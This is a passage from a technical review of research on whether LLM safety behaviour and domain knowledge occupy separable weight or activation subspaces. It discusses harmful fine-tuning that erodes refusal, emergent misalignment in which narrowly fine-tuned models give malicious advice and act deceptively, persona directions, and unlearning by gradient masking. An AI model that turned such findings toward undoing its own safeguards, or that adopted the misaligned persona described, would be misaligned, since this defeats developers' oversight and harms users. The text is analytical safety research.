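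Shuttleworth and colleagues found this kind of interference in practice when they examined the singular directions of whole weight matrices after fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions. LoRA, but not full fine-tuning, added large new directions nearly orthogonal to every singular direction of the original matrix. They call these intruder dimensions. In a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, they reduced the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language modelling, and lowered accuracy on the mathematics task by only 0.1%. Scaling down original directions of similar size made the damage worse. They used output directions and the full matrix, so their measurements aren't directly comparable with those of Mou and colleagues. But the results show that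 new directions can be nearly orthogonal to the old ones and still cause forgetting.

A different measurement by Mou and colleagues supports their conclusion better. An update affects a harmless prompt through ΔWx, so it has no effect if x has no component along the update's input directions, regardless of the original matrix's input directions. Using 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts, they measured how far training moved the activation at the last token. LoRA moved activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though its weight updates were larger in most layers. The LoRA update therefore acts fairly selectively on the prompts it is meant for, but this measurement doesn't show whether it needs a particular subspace to do so.

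Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning even without safety data. But when they trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next, LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. Mou and colleagues also trained in stages. After three rounds with different jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-7B had lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, and the jailbreak success rate had fallen to 14.55%. But all three rounds taught the model to refuse, so the result doesn't show whether a developer could add ten unrelated policies this way.

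### Safety compared with finance and code

To see whether safety is unusual, Mou and colleagues trained two more LoRA updates on Llama 3.1 8B, one for finance and one for code, using 4,000 examples each. The safety update had the lowest similarity to the original weights and lowered general benchmark scores the least. Mou and colleagues suggest that finance and code are more entangled with the model's existing knowledge than safety is.

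This is one of the few direct comparisons between a policy and domains, but it uses only one dataset for each. The finance and code answers may have been worse than the model's own, in which case imitating them would lower its scores whatever the subject. Llama 3.1 8B had also learned to refuse before this experiment, so the safety data mostly extended an existing behaviour. If the finance and code data moved A further from its random starting point, their similarity would rise for a reason unrelated to entanglement. Measuring how far A moved in each run would test this.

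Mou and colleagues compared each update with the original weights but not with the other updates, so the experiment does not test whether finance and code have separate subspaces. Comparing LoRA updates with each other could also mislead, because two runs that start from the same random A could have similar input subspaces even if one learned finance and the other code. If A starts differently, the input subspaces of two runs on the same finance data could overlap only at chance level. It is better to compare the output directions, since B starts at zero in every run.

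### Filtering later training

Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that if the alignment update contains a safety subspace, harmful fine-tuning should act largely inside it and harmless fine-tuning largely outside. They tested two candidate subspaces. One came from the alignment update, which is the difference in weights between a released instruction-tuned model and its base version. The other came from fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels.

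For each matrix, let U hold the top k output directions of the candidate update, and let Δ be the update from a later round of fine-tuning. Projecting Δ onto the span of U gives UUᵀΔ. Either this part or the remainder was added to the aligned weights, and the resulting model was tested. Two controls replaced U, one with k singular directions drawn at random from the same candidate update and the other with the top directions of a random matrix.

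The first experiment kept only the part of the weight update inside the subspace. Useful fine-tuning used mathematical word problems, and the resulting model was tested on the GSM8K benchmark. Harmful fine-tuning used 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

The top directions contained no more of either update than random directions did. If k was a quarter of the number of possible directions, for example, the subspace held about a quarter of the update's squared length. But the part of an update in the top directions changed behaviour more than an equally large part in random directions, for both useful and harmful updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply directions in which any update has a strong effect.

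The published scores allow a finer comparison than the paper makes. The aligned Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 47% of the GSM8K problems without fine-tuning, 61% with the full update from useful fine-tuning, and 53% with only the part of that update in the top quarter of directions. The top quarter kept 6 of the 14 points gained, or 43%. The table gives this share for each model, along with the share for the first control, a random quarter of the same update's directions.

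| Model | Mathematics gain kept: top quarter | Mathematics gain kept: random quarter | Harm increase kept: top quarter | Harm increase kept: random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the top directions helped mathematics and harm about equally. In the other three, their advantage over random directions was larger for harm. The evidence for this difference is weak because the mathematics figures for those three models depend on gaps of one point of accuracy, which is about one standard error on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 questions. In Llama 2 7B, the advantage for harm also disappeared when the training data mixed useful and harmful examples. Still, these figures do not show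 that the top alignment directions help both equally.

In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues used that mixture, with 20% harmful examples, and tried to remove the harm by subtracting the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. They report that usefulness and harmfulness fell together as they removed more directions, and that removing the top directions reduced usefulness more than removing random ones did, but did not reduce harmfulness any faster. The printed tables for this experiment do not match that description. Their captions refer to keeping the directions, and both scores rise with the number of directions, so the claim about removal depends on the plots.

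Removing directions did not damage the models in general. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU scores stayed within about one point in all the projection tests, and the models still refused only a few percent of harmless requests. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore found harm entangled with the newly learned skill in mathematics, not with the general capability that Mou and colleagues tried to preserve.

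### Overlap between updates and between activations

In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the top output directions of each pair of the useful, harmful and alignment updates. This did not require assuming that the alignment update contains the right subspace. They expected that if safety had its own subspace, the harmful and alignment updates would overlap most, because the harmful update undoes what the alignment update does. All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The harmful and alignment updates were not the pair with the most overlap in any layer of any model.

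This could be because the useful and harmful updates both started from the aligned model and used the same short training recipe, whereas the alignment update started from the base model and included all of its developers' later training. Comparing two unrelated useful updates, such as mathematics and translation, would show how much overlap the recipe alone produces. The same explanation doesn't work for the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, where the useful and safety updates overlapped most even though the safety and harmful updates both used data from BeaverTails.

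However, the safety tuning in those models was not very successful. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. Much of the update may have taught the model how to format answers, which useful fine-tuning also teaches. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight experiments on a Llama 3.2 1B model that they had safety-tuned with DPO, and found the same pattern.

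The fourth experiment compared activations instead of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through aligned and fine-tuned models, recorded the activation at the last generated token, and found the subspace that contained most of each set's activations. The subspaces for harmful prompts and mathematics problems overlapped well above chance, and sometimes more than the subspaces for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset did not change the result.

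This test could easily miss a small refusal subspace, because activation sets with high overlap can still be perfectly separable along one direction, as in the example of physics and biology abstracts. The two harmful sets also differ in format, since BeaverTails contains questions and ToxiGen contains statements. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that directions found in activations can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes safety alone.

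### The largest changes and the most specific ones

The main weakness of the filtering experiments is that SVD ranks directions by size rather than function. Suppose instruction tuning changes a matrix by 10 units along an output direction that affects the quality of every answer, and by 1 unit along another that affects only refusal. SVD would rank the first direction higher, and keeping or removing it would change usefulness and harmfulness together, even though a direction specific to refusal exists.

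The alignment updates that Ponkshe and colleagues used are probably of this kind, because instruction tuning teaches much more than safety. Their subspaces were also large. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the smallest contained 40 directions and the next smallest 1,024, while researchers studying activations have controlled refusal with one to five. A few refusal directions among a thousand others would be hard to detect. Projecting one layer at a time, which they tried in Qwen2.5-1.5B, does not solve this problem. Their results are evidence against using the top singular directions as a safety filter, but much weaker evidence against the existence of any safety subspace.

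Other ways of choosing directions may work better. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) models activations as sparse sums of concept directions. Under that assumption, it proves that looking for the safety subspace in the original activations leaves an error that cannot be eliminated, while a sparse autoencoder can make the error arbitrarily small. If the assumption holds, the proof gives a reason why the standard method could miss a subspace that exists. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) adds practical evidence from a defence that constrains later fine-tuning with a projection learned from a few hundred prompts. Removing the projection raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52%, while accuracy on the new task stayed at about 28%. In that test, the projection reduced harm without a comparable loss of usefulness.

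### Whether other data give the same weights

If a safety region is a property of the model, it should not depend on which harmful prompts are used to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with methods that select individual weights, rows and columns of matrices, or weights in a LoRA update. These methods select sets of coordinates rather than subspaces in the sense used so far, but the stability problem is the same. They ran each method on ten safety datasets and divided the number of components selected every time by the number selected at least once. This ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases, and 0.01 in one. It fell further when they removed components that also mattered for harmless instructions, from 0.62 to 0.16 for one method on Llama 2 7B.

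Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. Some of these overlaps, however, are far above chance. One scoring method that selected the top 1% of weights reached 0.29, whereas if each of the ten datasets had selected a random 1%, essentially no weights would appear in all ten selections. The datasets clearly share a common core of weights. The overlap drops after removing components important for harmless instructions, which suggests that much of this core matters for almost any text. Running the same procedure on ten datasets about another subject, such as cooking, would show whether the rest of the core is larger for safety than for that subject.

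Nine of the ten datasets also came from a single source. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine to the others lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the dataset from a different source lowered it by 23.7%. The apparent stability therefore comes partly from using similar data.

Two papers use gradients, which give the direction of a single training step, to argue that safety occupies a compact subspace. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that gradients from refusal examples are low-rank and that a single example gives nearly the same gradient as a whole batch. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also finds that safety gradients are low-rank, while gradients from ordinary tasks span many dimensions. These results could arise because refusals tend to be short and alike. For one weight matrix, the gradient from an example is a sum of rank-one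 terms, one per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. A fair comparison would use an ordinary task with equally short and repetitive answers, such as replying "I'm happy to help" to every request.

### Experiments that could decide

One could test Mou and colleagues' explanation by freezing A and training only B on the same refusal data in two sets of runs. A would contain random directions in the first set and the top eight input directions of the original weights in the second. If orthogonality protects general capability, the second set should reduce general capability clearly more for the same gain in safety. If the two sets do equally well, the low rank of the update or its small effect on harmless prompts would be a better explanation. Repeating the random runs with different seeds would also show whether refusal needs a particular input subspace. If dozens of nearly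 orthogonal subspaces all worked, developers could train refusal into almost any subspace, and no single one would be the model's safety subspace.

For Ponkshe and colleagues' question, one would choose directions by how specific they are to harm instead of how large they are. For an output direction u, a simple score is

specificity of u = ‖uᵀΔ_harmful‖² / ‖uᵀΔ_useful‖²

where each Δ combines updates from several datasets and seeds. One would find the few directions with the highest scores, remove them from updates on harmful and useful datasets that played no part in the search, and compare the effects on behaviour. A search over thousands of dimensions will always find some directions with high scores, so the test on new datasets matters more than the scores themselves.

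The best control would be to run the same search for a harmless subject, such as code compared with translation. If removing the resulting directions from new updates stopped the model from learning code but barely affected other learning, that would be evidence for a domain subspace. If the search worked for code but not for harm, that would support Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety is unusually hard to separate. The opposite result would support the claim by Mou and colleagues that safety is easier to separate than other domains.

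## Narrow fine-tuning as an experiment

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset tests whether subspaces are separate without anyone choosing directions in advance. A researcher trains a model on one subject and then tests it on others. If the model's behavior in medicine were separate from its behavior elsewhere, training it to give bad medical advice should change little outside medicine. If its answers on other subjects also change, the training must have altered something that those subjects share with medicine.

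Such a wide spread would be evidence against a separate disposition for each domain, but it would not rule out separate subspaces for domain knowledge. A model could keep medical and financial knowledge in separate subspaces and still have one direction that controls how careful its answers are. Training on reckless medical advice could then move the shared direction and leave the knowledge unchanged.

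### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code when the user had not asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that some of the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate depended heavily on the questions. Answers were misaligned in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

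Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. It also largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. However, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained with this educational framing still write insecure code, and that they give some misaligned answers when the prompt mentions teaching a cybersecurity class. The framing seems to have made part of the effect depend on context instead of preventing it.

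### A persona subspace found before training

One explanation is that models already represent what kind of character is writing, and that narrow training shifts this persona for every subject at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this explanation using sparse autoencoders. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. It studies one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 blocks and a width of 5,120.

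Nadaf extracts a persona subspace for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) as follows:

1. For each of 12 questions, the model writes one answer under a neutral system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation.
2. The model processes the question and this same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes a dangerously reckless writer and once after one that describes a cautious writer.
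3. At each of 24 middle blocks, one averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one.
4. SVD on the resulting 288 differences gives the top four directions.

The answer is identical in both runs, so the difference can't come from its content. The difference can still reflect the wording of the system prompts, because the answer's tokens attend to them.

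The four persona subspaces have an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random subspaces. The code subspace also overlaps with the medicine subspace, at 0.479. But random subspaces are a weak baseline. When Nadaf applied the same procedure to contrasts in writing style and in topic, the overlaps between domains were 0.801 and 0.455, respectively. Much of the 0.513 could therefore come from the procedure, which uses the same model, the same blocks and similar prompts in every domain.

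Comparing the contrasts with each other is more informative. Nadaf combined the four subspaces for each contrast into a core of rank 8. The persona core overlaps the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, compared with about 0.0016 expected by chance. If the procedure alone made the four persona subspaces similar, the persona core should resemble the other two cores much more closely. The four domains therefore seem to share something specific to the described writer, although part of it concerns style.

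### Removing the subspace during training

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a rank-4 version of the subspace at each of blocks 18, 24 and 30. In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the subspace out of the stream at these blocks for every token, then switched the projection off before testing. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

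| Intervention | Misaligned answers outside the domain | Bad advice within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations during training | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuning of output matrices only | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
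| The same, with only the persona part of the weight gradient kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the persona subspace from the activations prevented misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions, but it also eliminated the behaviour the training was supposed to teach. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the broad disposition can be separated from the narrow one. Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice may be one instance of the broad disposition. The two columns are not independent either, because both come from the same alignment score with different thresholds.

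The projected model's average alignment score was about 93, close to the roughly 95 that the same model scores without fine-tuning. It may have learned very little, or it may have learned to give bad advice only while the projection kept the subspace empty. In the second case, the subspace would have filled again once Nadaf switched the projection off, perhaps with the values of a cautious assistant. Testing the model with the projection still on would distinguish between these explanations.

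The random control is weak because, as is usual for small random subspaces, it removes much less of the activation than the persona subspace does, and Nadaf drew only one. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, so Nadaf also tried removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that direction, and misalignment still fell to zero. Nadaf did not test the projected model's general capability.

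Adding the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4% as the addition grew from 10% to 30% of the activation's typical length. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The persona direction clearly affects later blocks, though this is less surprising because it came from prompts describing a harmful writer.

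Removing the subspace has less effect after training is over. Nadaf removed it from a published model, which others had fine-tuned on bad advice, while the model was generating answers. Misaligned answers fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The model may have learned other ways to produce misaligned answers that don't depend on the subspace, or the intervention may be weaker at that stage.

Nadaf interprets the results as evidence that a model treats bad training data as information about who wrote it. The educational control should support this interpretation, because it keeps the same code but changes the apparent intent. But in Nadaf's runs, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while those trained with the educational framing did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7%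 more strongly than the same code with the educational framing, as expected, but ordinary chat data pushed it more strongly than either.

### Activation subspaces and weight subspaces

The table's last three rows come from models in which Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream. Projecting the persona subspace out of their gradients prevents training from changing what these matrices write in that subspace, but it had no effect on misalignment.

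The two projections can have different effects. Suppose the stream has two numbers, the first number is the persona direction, and a later block already adds the second number to the first. Fine-tuning trains an earlier block to write (0, 3). This update has no component along the persona direction, so a filter on the gradient doesn't remove it. The later block then turns (0, 3) into (3, 3), which gives the model the new persona. Projecting the first number out of the activation after the later block would leave (0, 3) and prevent this.

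Removing the subspace from activations is therefore the stronger constraint. It removes whatever reaches the chosen blocks along the persona direction, including contributions from weights that training never changed. The gradient filter only restricts what the weight updates add along that direction. Nadaf's two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so their results are not exactly comparable.

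Training can produce misalignment through the weight subspace, although it doesn't need these directions to do so. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient in the persona subspace, with at most 12 of 5,120 output directions, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. A run restricted to 12 random directions would show whether the persona directions are especially effective.

Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition by editing weights. One edit subtracted the persona component from the weight updates of published misaligned models, but this did not make the models less misaligned. The component made up only 0.3% of the updates, close to the 0.23% expected for 12 random directions.

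Another edit projected the persona subspace out of six output matrices in the original model. Nadaf then repeated the extraction and found about 97% of the new persona subspace inside the one the edit was meant to clear. The paper describes the structure as having "re-formed", but no training took place after the edit. Nadaf's appendix explains that the 97% measures what remains readable in the activations rather than any regrowth in the weights. The result is not surprising, because the other 90 of the model's 96 output matrices could still write to the subspace.

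Nadaf also measured how large an addition along the persona direction was needed to raise the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, by a set amount. The smallest tested addition that was enough was the same with and without this edit. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the edit suppressed the disposition instead of removing it. But the test adds the direction directly to the stream, and editing output matrices hardly changes how later blocks read it, so even an edit that stopped the model from ever writing the direction could give the same result.

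Nadaf built a different weight subspace, with eight directions, from the weight updates of three misaligned models. It contained 17.1% of a new harmful update, about a hundred times the chance level. Blocking it during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's preference for competent answers over refusals when asked to write as a bad character also fell sharply. So even a subspace that holds a large share of the update may be largely dispensable, because training can use other directions.

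Nadaf did not measure the overlap between this weight subspace and the persona subspace in the activations, and calls the idea that they are parts of one structure an interpretation. The distinction between weight and activation subspaces matters when looking for a safety subspace in weight updates, because an update can cause the policy behaviour even if its component along the policy's activation subspace is no larger than chance. This can happen because existing weights can convert one direction into another.

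### Independent results from 2026

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides the closest independent support, using other sizes of Qwen2.5. According to Nadaf's summary, removing a persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. This is better evidence of separation than Nadaf's own experiment, though the rates are low and the removal was incomplete.

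Drake and Eberstadt also found that misalignment depended on the training method. In the 32-billion-parameter model, low-rank LoRA on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3% and moved activations slightly away from the persona direction. Steering a smaller model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. The training may have compensated for the steering, which pushes the activations' component along the persona direction below zero instead of holding it at zero, as projection does.

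Compensation has also occurred in other attempts to block the disposition. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalised changes in a chosen set of sparse-autoencoder directions. The penalty worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned with longer training. The paper's later tests suggest that the set omitted some relevant directions. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment stayed at 0.02% after a second pass, so removing a subspace completely may be harder to circumvent than a penalty.

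Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models tended to be more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping training early could therefore keep the narrow skill without the broad misalignment, which is hard to explain if the two always depend on the same subspace. By contrast, Nadaf's model was already misaligned in 30.0% of answers a quarter of the way through training on financial advice.

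Findings conflict more directly on whether different datasets lead to the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment directions from fine-tuned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The comparison did not test removing a random direction, so general disruption could account for some of the increase.

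Format seems to matter as much as subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Both changes made the training less effective, and across all their tests the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The overlap Nadaf found between medicine and code does not contradict this, because it comes from prompts to a model before fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the training data was only financial and sports advice, which share a format, so we don't know whether the same subspace would have the same effect during training on code.

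Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations, before fine-tuning, were closer to the average activation on the harmful training data. They measured this distance for 822 prompts in each original model, and its rank correlation with harm after fine-tuning averaged −0.73 across 12 tests. Harmful system prompts did not produce this pattern consistently, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning just switches on a general evil persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the narrow training could predict alignment scores after it.

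The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged up to 20 prompts at a time and chose the best layer for each model. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to give a harmful answer. Even so, the gradient suggests something between a separate disposition for each domain and a single one for all, since training on one subject can affect all the others but affects similar prompts most.

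The persona may also change in more than one way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on insecure code makes models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice makes them recommend harmful actions. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, removing Nadaf's subspace might prevent this damage, or it might impair the model's ability to represent characters. Asking the projected model to play several characters would help distinguish these possibilities.

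Small details of the data can also change the conclusions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately and protect it from further harmful training, but the protection depended largely on the lengths of the answers. When the answers had similar lengths, the researchers could make the model misaligned again.

### Traces of the training subject on unrelated text

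Narrow training can also leave a direction for its subject in activations on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method for finding it the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the original activation from the fine-tuned one and average the difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

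average difference at position j = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They then convert this vector into words, or add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the vector, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about high-growth stocks.

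The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, express a liking for cats or play a word-guessing game. Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could ask each model five questions and had to work out what the model had been trained to do. Another language model graded the agent's answers.

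| Information available to the agent | Broad aim identified | Specific details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

To find out why the traces were so clear, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the original model's component. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, while the third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, by about as much as in a control that used differences between real activations, which is stricter than using random directions. The results support their explanation that the models had overfitted. Since every training document was about the same subject, a model could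 improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time.

Such a direction is active even on unrelated text, so it does not distinguish its subject from others. It is easy to mistake for a domain subspace because it has rank 1, it identifies the subject, and adding it produces text about the subject. A medicine direction found by comparing a model before and after medical fine-tuning could therefore reflect how uniform the training data was and reveal little about how the original model represents medicine.

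The traces also depend on narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and a weaker one in models adapted to a domain with more varied data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces substantially. When there were as many ordinary documents as fine-tuning documents, the agent's average grade in every setting fell below the level for identifying the broad aim. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models with ordinary, more varied training.

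This warning applies to part of Nadaf's evidence. The persona subspace comes from a model before harmful fine-tuning, so overfitting can't have created it. But Nadaf also reports that the activations of three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random weight updates. Six of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues examined were trained on the same three kinds of data. Because all three datasets consist of advice, some of the shared shift could reflect that format. Models trained on good advice in the same format would be a better baseline than random updates.

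## Training models to keep a domain or policy separate

Most of the methods so far look for a subspace in a model that was not trained to have one. Developers can also choose during training where a domain or behaviour should go, then delete that part afterwards. If the deletion removes knowledge of virology, for example, and leaves everything else intact, a transformer can evidently keep virology separate. Neither this result nor the slots that PolicyMem learns would show that ordinary training produces the same separation.

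### Routing gradients to a chosen place

Training uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error on a text to find how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of this calculation depending on the text. If a is the output of some part of the model, and m is a list of zeros and ones chosen for the text, they replace a with

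m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the model's output stays the same. But at this point in the model, the error can travel back only through the entries where m is 1.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one entry of the residual stream, entry 0, in layers 6–18. After training, the output vector for "California" aligned with entry 0 more closely than any other token's did. Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida came soon after, although the researchers had not restricted gradients for those words. Adding a single number to entry 0 made the model write about California. Entry 0 is a rank-1 subspace that the researchers chose before training. It covers more than the one word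 they targeted, which also means it isn't specific to California.

Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove a more dangerous subject from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. This raised the loss (the average prediction error) by 1.69 on biology texts from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The removal looked specific to biology only after 32 steps of repair training on web text. Even after further training on two of the biology texts, the loss on such texts was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on web text.

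### Which text may change which weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with the aim of removing biology. In every block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. The rules for training depend on the label of the text:

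| Text | Part of the model in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All of it | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All but the reserved weights, which are set to zero | All but the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All weights |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The second rule prepares the model for this by including training steps without them. The 2024 method blocks gradients at the activations, so the routed text can still change the matrices that write the neurons' output back to the residual stream. The newer method calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the protected weights.

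Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Of the remaining text, 10% was labelled "other subjects" and 90% was treated as unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues compared the resulting model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

At any given loss on general topics, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. On neighbouring subjects, its final loss was between theirs. It therefore kept some of the medicine and chemistry that strict filtering removes, while learning less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did. It also learned everything else more slowly. Shilov and colleagues put this slowdown at 5% of the training compute in one part of their paper and 6% in another.

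Masking differs most from filtering on unlabelled text. A filter can't remove a biology passage that nobody has labelled, so the model learns from it normally. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although it had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the model.

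Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Training on labelled Spanish text first makes the reserved weights good at Spanish. These weights then help predict unlabelled Spanish too, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues checked this by comparing gradient sizes. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

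Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that is a narrow range of very small models. Spanish is also an unusually easy domain to separate because it shares few words with English, while medicine and general biology have far more in common.

### How fast the domain comes back

A model that does badly on biology after a deletion may still hold the knowledge in a form that a little training can restore. The strictest test of separation therefore has three steps:

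1. Remove the domain, and check how much general capability the model has lost.
2. Train a reference model on the same data without the domain, so that it never learns it.
3. Train both models on the same domain text, and count the tokens each needs to reach the loss of an ordinary model.

The result is easiest to read as a ratio:

relearning ratio = tokens needed after removal / tokens needed by the reference

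A ratio near 1 means removal was about as thorough as never learning the domain, while a ratio near 0 means most of the knowledge remained.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on the Wikipedia models, with equal amounts of biology and other text. They included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of the unwanted material. The ratios below are relative to the strictly filtered model.

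| Model | Biology tokens needed | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 1 |

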